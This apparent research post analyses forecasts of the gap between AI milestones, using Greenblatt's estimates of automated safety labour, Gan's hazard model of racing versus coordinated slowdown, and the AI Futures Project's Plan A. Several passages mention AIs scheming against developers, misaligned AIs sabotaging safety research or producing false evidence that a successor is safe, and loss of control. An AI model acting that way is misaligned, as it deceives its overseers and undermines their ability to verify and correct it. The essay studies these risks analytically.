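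Greenblatt guesses that this company might have the equivalent of 3 million years of expert labour every year, from AIs that each work about 50 times as fast as a human. That means 60,000 AIs running at once, with 12,000 of them on safety. In two months, each would do 100 months of work, so the safety effort would roughly equal 10,000 top experts working for eight years. In six months, it would equal the same experts working for 25 years. The AIs would also improve during this time, which would raise the total.

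Greenblatt acknowledges that the plan could still fail if takeoff is very fast or alignment is very difficult. The AIs would also have little computing power for each year of work, so theoretical research would benefit much more than large experiments. If alignment depends on training runs that take weeks, there may be time for only a few of them in two months, however fast the AIs think.

A critic objected that Greenblatt starts by assuming the AIs are aligned, which is much of what he needs to show. Greenblatt estimated a roughly 40 per cent chance that AIs at this level would scheme against their developers if nobody worked on preventing it. He also thought AIs were unlikely to be as well aligned as his argument requires by default, though modest effort could plausibly make them so. The critic doubted that safety research would keep up in any case, because the same AIs would also speed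 up capability research.

The value of a gap therefore depends on both its length and *A*₁. Twelve thousand misaligned AIs could spend the same two months producing convincing but false evidence that their successor is safe. A short gap with aligned AIs might lead to a safer successor than a much longer gap with AIs that sabotage the research.

### A model of the gap between two milestones

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calculates how the gap between the Automated Coder and TED-AI would affect the probability of catastrophe, defined as a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI. Gan treats misalignment as the source of the danger.

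Capability *F* again runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at TED-AI. Each company spends 5 per cent of its computing power on safety research, chooses a share *x* for capability research, and uses the rest to serve customers. Its computing power doubles every six months, and research goes twice as fast with four times as much of it. At *x* = 50 per cent, which Gan calls full speed, the gap is 18 months. For any other share, the gap *T* in months follows from

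2^(*T*/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(50% ÷ *x*).

Cutting *x* to 25 per cent lengthens the gap to only about 22 months, because a slower company has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

Meanwhile, safety research builds up a stock of knowledge *S*, at a steady rate of about 0.086 a month. The *hazard* is the rate per month at which a catastrophe occurs if none has happened yet:

hazard = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × d*F*/d*t*] × e^(−*S*).

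The term *h*(*F*) is the danger of having a model of that capability in use, and it adds up for as long as the company stays at that level. The term with *k*(*F*) is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, so it adds up with each gain in capability. Knowledge reduces both terms. A year of safety research adds about 1.03 to *S*, which multiplies the hazard at every later level by e^(−1.03), or 0.36.

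Adding up the hazard over the whole gap gives a total *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is

*P* = 1 − e^(−*H*).

At full speed, the hazard *H* is 1.39 and *P* is 75 per cent. Three-quarters of the hazard comes in the second half of the capability scale, which a company at that speed crosses in the last three months.

Going slower has opposite effects on the two parts of this calculation. The company knows more about safety when it reaches each level, but it also spends longer there. In Gan's main scenario, the extra knowledge matters more:

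| Who chooses the speed | Share for capability research | Automated Coder to TED-AI | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing companies | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three racing companies | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing companies | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three companies under a common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three companies under a common rule, with no deadline | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

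The common rule sets the same research share for every company, and Gan picks the share that maximises the companies' combined payoff. That payoff leaves out any harm to the rest of the world. The companies would wait 69 months just to protect what they stand to lose.

A share of 0.06 per cent is further from a pause than it looks, because computing power doubles more than eleven times in 69 months. By the end, 0.06 per cent of a company's computing power is more than its entire supply at the start.

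Racing companies don't wait because each one counts only its own share of the danger it adds, and because a month's delay lowers its chance of dominating the market. Gan calculates that a racing company would accept another month of delay only if the delay lowered *H* by about 0.083, while under the common rule a reduction of 0.0025 is enough. One cautious company would make little difference. If only one of the three adopted the 0.06 per cent share, the others would cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent, and the probability of catastrophe would fall only to 57 per cent.

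### Which results come from the calibration?

The row for three racing companies is an input to Gan's model. The AI Futures Project offered the 18 months and the 75 per cent "for the sake of example", and said it was highly uncertain about both takeoff speed and how hard alignment is. Gan assumed the 50 per cent research share, then set the commercial advantage of arriving early at the value that makes three companies choose that share.

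The benefit of delay also comes largely from an input. The AI Futures Project guessed that its system of risk caps could lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 per cent. Gan treats this drop as the effect of a one-year pause at the Automated Coder with computing power held fixed, and works out how fast safety knowledge must grow to produce it. The year of learning cuts the remaining hazard from 1.39 to 0.49, and the wait itself adds about 0.02, for a total of 0.51, or a 40 per cent probability of catastrophe. The 6 per cent in the table therefore depends on the assumption that a year of research would help this much.

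If people learned nothing from safety research, delay would only prolong the danger, so neither racing companies nor companies under a common rule would slow down.

The model adds to these inputs an estimate of how much racing and coordination differ. The difference persists under several changes to the assumptions. When Gan starts from a 25 per cent probability of catastrophe at full speed, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 per cent with a research share of 0.72 per cent, which implies a gap of about 48 months by the formula above. When the full-speed gap is 36 months instead of 18, the common rule lengthens it to 84 months and lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 4 per cent.

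Very short gaps fit the model less well. If the full-speed gap is under about 13 months, no commercial advantage makes companies settle on a 50 per cent share. Packing the same danger into fewer months makes each month at a given level more dangerous, so a company gains more safety by getting through that level faster. With a nine-month gap and the original commercial advantage, companies race at the maximum share of 95 per cent.

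Gan's model makes two simplifications that affect how it compares with other arguments. In its main scenario, safety knowledge grows at the same rate however capable the AIs are. This leaves out Greenblatt's point that better AIs could do years of safety work in a month, and the possibility that misaligned AIs would ruin that work. The model also assumes that the danger ends at TED-AI, perhaps because a TED-AI still under human control could help align its successors. It therefore omits the step from TED-AI to superintelligence, which may be the hardest one to get right.

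A low probability of catastrophe also doesn't necessarily mean a high probability of alignment, because people might keep a misaligned AI under control until takeoff is over. That outcome would count as a success in the model.

### When delay makes the next stage faster

During a pause, research stops but chip production usually continues. Suppose a company pauses for a year just after reaching the Automated Coder. Its computing power quadruples in that time, so its research goes twice as fast when it resumes. In Gan's formula, 1.83 becomes 0.91, and the remaining research takes about 11 months instead of 18. Including the pause, the gap is about 23 months, so the 12-month pause delays TED-AI by only about five months.

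If the company pauses just *before* the Automated Coder, TED-AI arrives on almost the same date. But the gap between the two milestones shrinks from 18 months to 11, because the pause now comes before both. This gives people more time to prepare with weaker AIs and less with stronger ones.

One of the main arguments for building advanced AI soon is that takeoff would then be slower, leaving more time during it to align the AI. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs this case, which is behind OpenAI's strategy, after Altman had written that many people at the company considered this combination the safest. Using up the available computing power now leaves less for a sudden jump later. People also learn more from working on powerful systems than on weak ones, so it may be worth giving up months before takeoff to gain months during it. The case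 also depends on coordination being easier now, while only a few companies are at the frontier.

The post, written by people outside OpenAI, doesn't fully endorse the argument. It says long timelines with an equally slow takeoff would be better still, so the argument depends on the claim that rushing now makes takeoff slower later. One reader objected that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology and that no company can just choose a slow takeoff. Another guessed that a pause would gain six months now and lose three later, close to the ratio in the example above.

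Part of the case has weakened since then. The post described all the frontier companies as Western and expected coordination with Chinese companies to be harder, but the AI Futures Project now puts America's lead over China at about four to eight months. Companies can also add computing power so quickly that using up today's supply may do little to prevent a sudden jump later. The argument is stronger as a warning about pauses that don't restrict chip production.

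### When delay lets rivals catch up

A pause may also let a less careful developer take the lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely. That is longer than the current American lead because Chinese companies learn from American models and algorithms, and would have less to copy during a pause. The companies' own pauses in 2026 lasted only weeks.

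Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this race. A follower starts six months behind and gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries, so it needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops. Some national safety rules can lower the probability of catastrophe from the leader's own AI but raise the global probability. This happens in the model when the rules delay the leader mostly near the end of takeoff, because the follower can then catch up when both countries have very capable AI. The AI Futures Project wants most of the delay at that stage, so its advice for one country could increase global risk if a rival is racing.

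An international agreement could avoid this. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published Plan A, which calls for a verified slowdown by the United States and China. In *AI 2040*, the scenario that sets out the plan, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The two countries make a deal in 2029, pause AI development in 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume it in 2040. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and companies publish their research.

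Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, told Axios' *First look* that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". His co-author Kokotajlo said a delay would give society more time to solve the problems that superintelligence creates. The five-year pause would come between TED-AI and superintelligence, just after the point where Gan's model assumes the danger is over.

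A pause that long would be hard to maintain. If computing power keeps growing, the longer the pause lasts, the less time a country that secretly resumes research needs to reach the old frontier. In Gan's example, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of a pause to 5.74 months two years later. After 18.9 months, it drops below about 6.9 months, and the monitoring needed to deter cheating then costs more than the agreement is worth to at least one side. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to 31.8 months, still well short of the five years in Plan A. The example shows why an agreement may get harder to keep, but it doesn't show that Plan A would fail, because its costs and benefits are assumptions.

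The AI Futures Project shares part of this worry. It calls unused computing power "dry tinder" because takeoff could be very fast if an agreement collapsed. *AI 2040* therefore includes a scheme for mutually assured destruction of computing power.

One reader of the announcement raised the related problem that researchers might find an algorithm so efficient that it produces superhuman AI on modest hardware, which chip inspectors could miss. A reply pointed out that Plan A also tries to slow progress in algorithms. But if the plan slows that progress while the supply of chips grows, more computing power will be available when a breakthrough does happen. Another commenter would rather restrict the supply of chips and let research on algorithms continue, and thought this alone could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

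### An example with two speeds

If longer gaps do improve the chances of alignment, the dates of milestones and alignment cannot be statistically independent.

Take an example with invented numbers. Takeoff is either fast, lasting 12 months, or slow, lasting 60 months, and the two are equally likely. Alignment succeeds in 20 per cent of fast takeoffs and 60 per cent of slow ones. Out of 100 takeoffs, we would expect:

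| | Aligned | Misaligned | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast (12 months) | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Slow (60 months) | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Average length | 48 months | 28 months | 36 months |

Aligned takeoffs take (10 × 12 + 30 × 60) ÷ 40 = 48 months on average, and misaligned ones take (40 × 12 + 20 × 60) ÷ 60 = 28 months. In this example the speed comes first and affects whether alignment succeeds, so alignment doesn't cause the 20-month difference, although someone who saw only the averages might think it does.

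An observer who starts with a 40 per cent probability of alignment should still raise it to 60 per cent after seeing a slow takeoff, or lower it to 20 per cent after seeing a fast one.

Comparing the averages can even give the wrong direction for an effect. Suppose takeoffs that end well also have more cooperative AIs early on, and this cooperation shortens each of those takeoffs by six months. The aligned takeoffs would then average 42 months, still 14 months longer than the misaligned ones, even though cooperation made them faster.

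### What a forecast should state

A forecast of a gap can depend on what people do, on whether the AI is aligned, or on neither. The AI Futures Project forecasts a gap of 18 months if AI development proceeds at full speed. A forecaster who thinks governments or companies will slow down should expect the actual gap to be longer.

The difference can be large even for someone with a single set of beliefs. Suppose a forecaster accepts Gan's figures and thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that three companies race, a 20 per cent chance of a common rule with a 12-month limit on delay, and a 10 per cent chance of a common rule with no deadline. These probabilities are invented, but they show how far the answers can differ:

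| What the forecast assumes | Automated Coder to TED-AI |
|---|---|
| Companies race | 18 months |
| Nothing about policy or outcome | About 26 months |
| No catastrophe happens | About 34 months |
| A common rule with no deadline | 69 months |

The third figure is higher than the second because slow takeoffs make up a larger share of the cases that end well. Two forecasters who published 18 months and 34 months might seem to disagree about the technology when they had only answered different questions.

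Forecasters should also distinguish between what they would infer from seeing a slow takeoff and what they expect from a law that slows takeoff. In the example with two speeds, the AI has a 60 per cent chance of being aligned if takeoff is slow. Slow takeoffs might do better because people use the extra time well. If so, a law that slowed takeoff could help just as much. But perhaps takeoff is slow only where governments are careful, and careful governments also pay for more alignment research. In that case, a law that added months without adding that research would help less than forecasters would expect from the 60 per cent figure.

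A forecast that assumes alignment should state which system is aligned. If it is the Automated Coder, the forecast covers how that system's behaviour and people's trust in it affect the work that follows. If it is the TED-AI at the end, the forecast also takes into account that longer gaps may have made alignment more likely. The two forecasts could therefore give different numbers of months even if the forecaster's view of AI research is the same.
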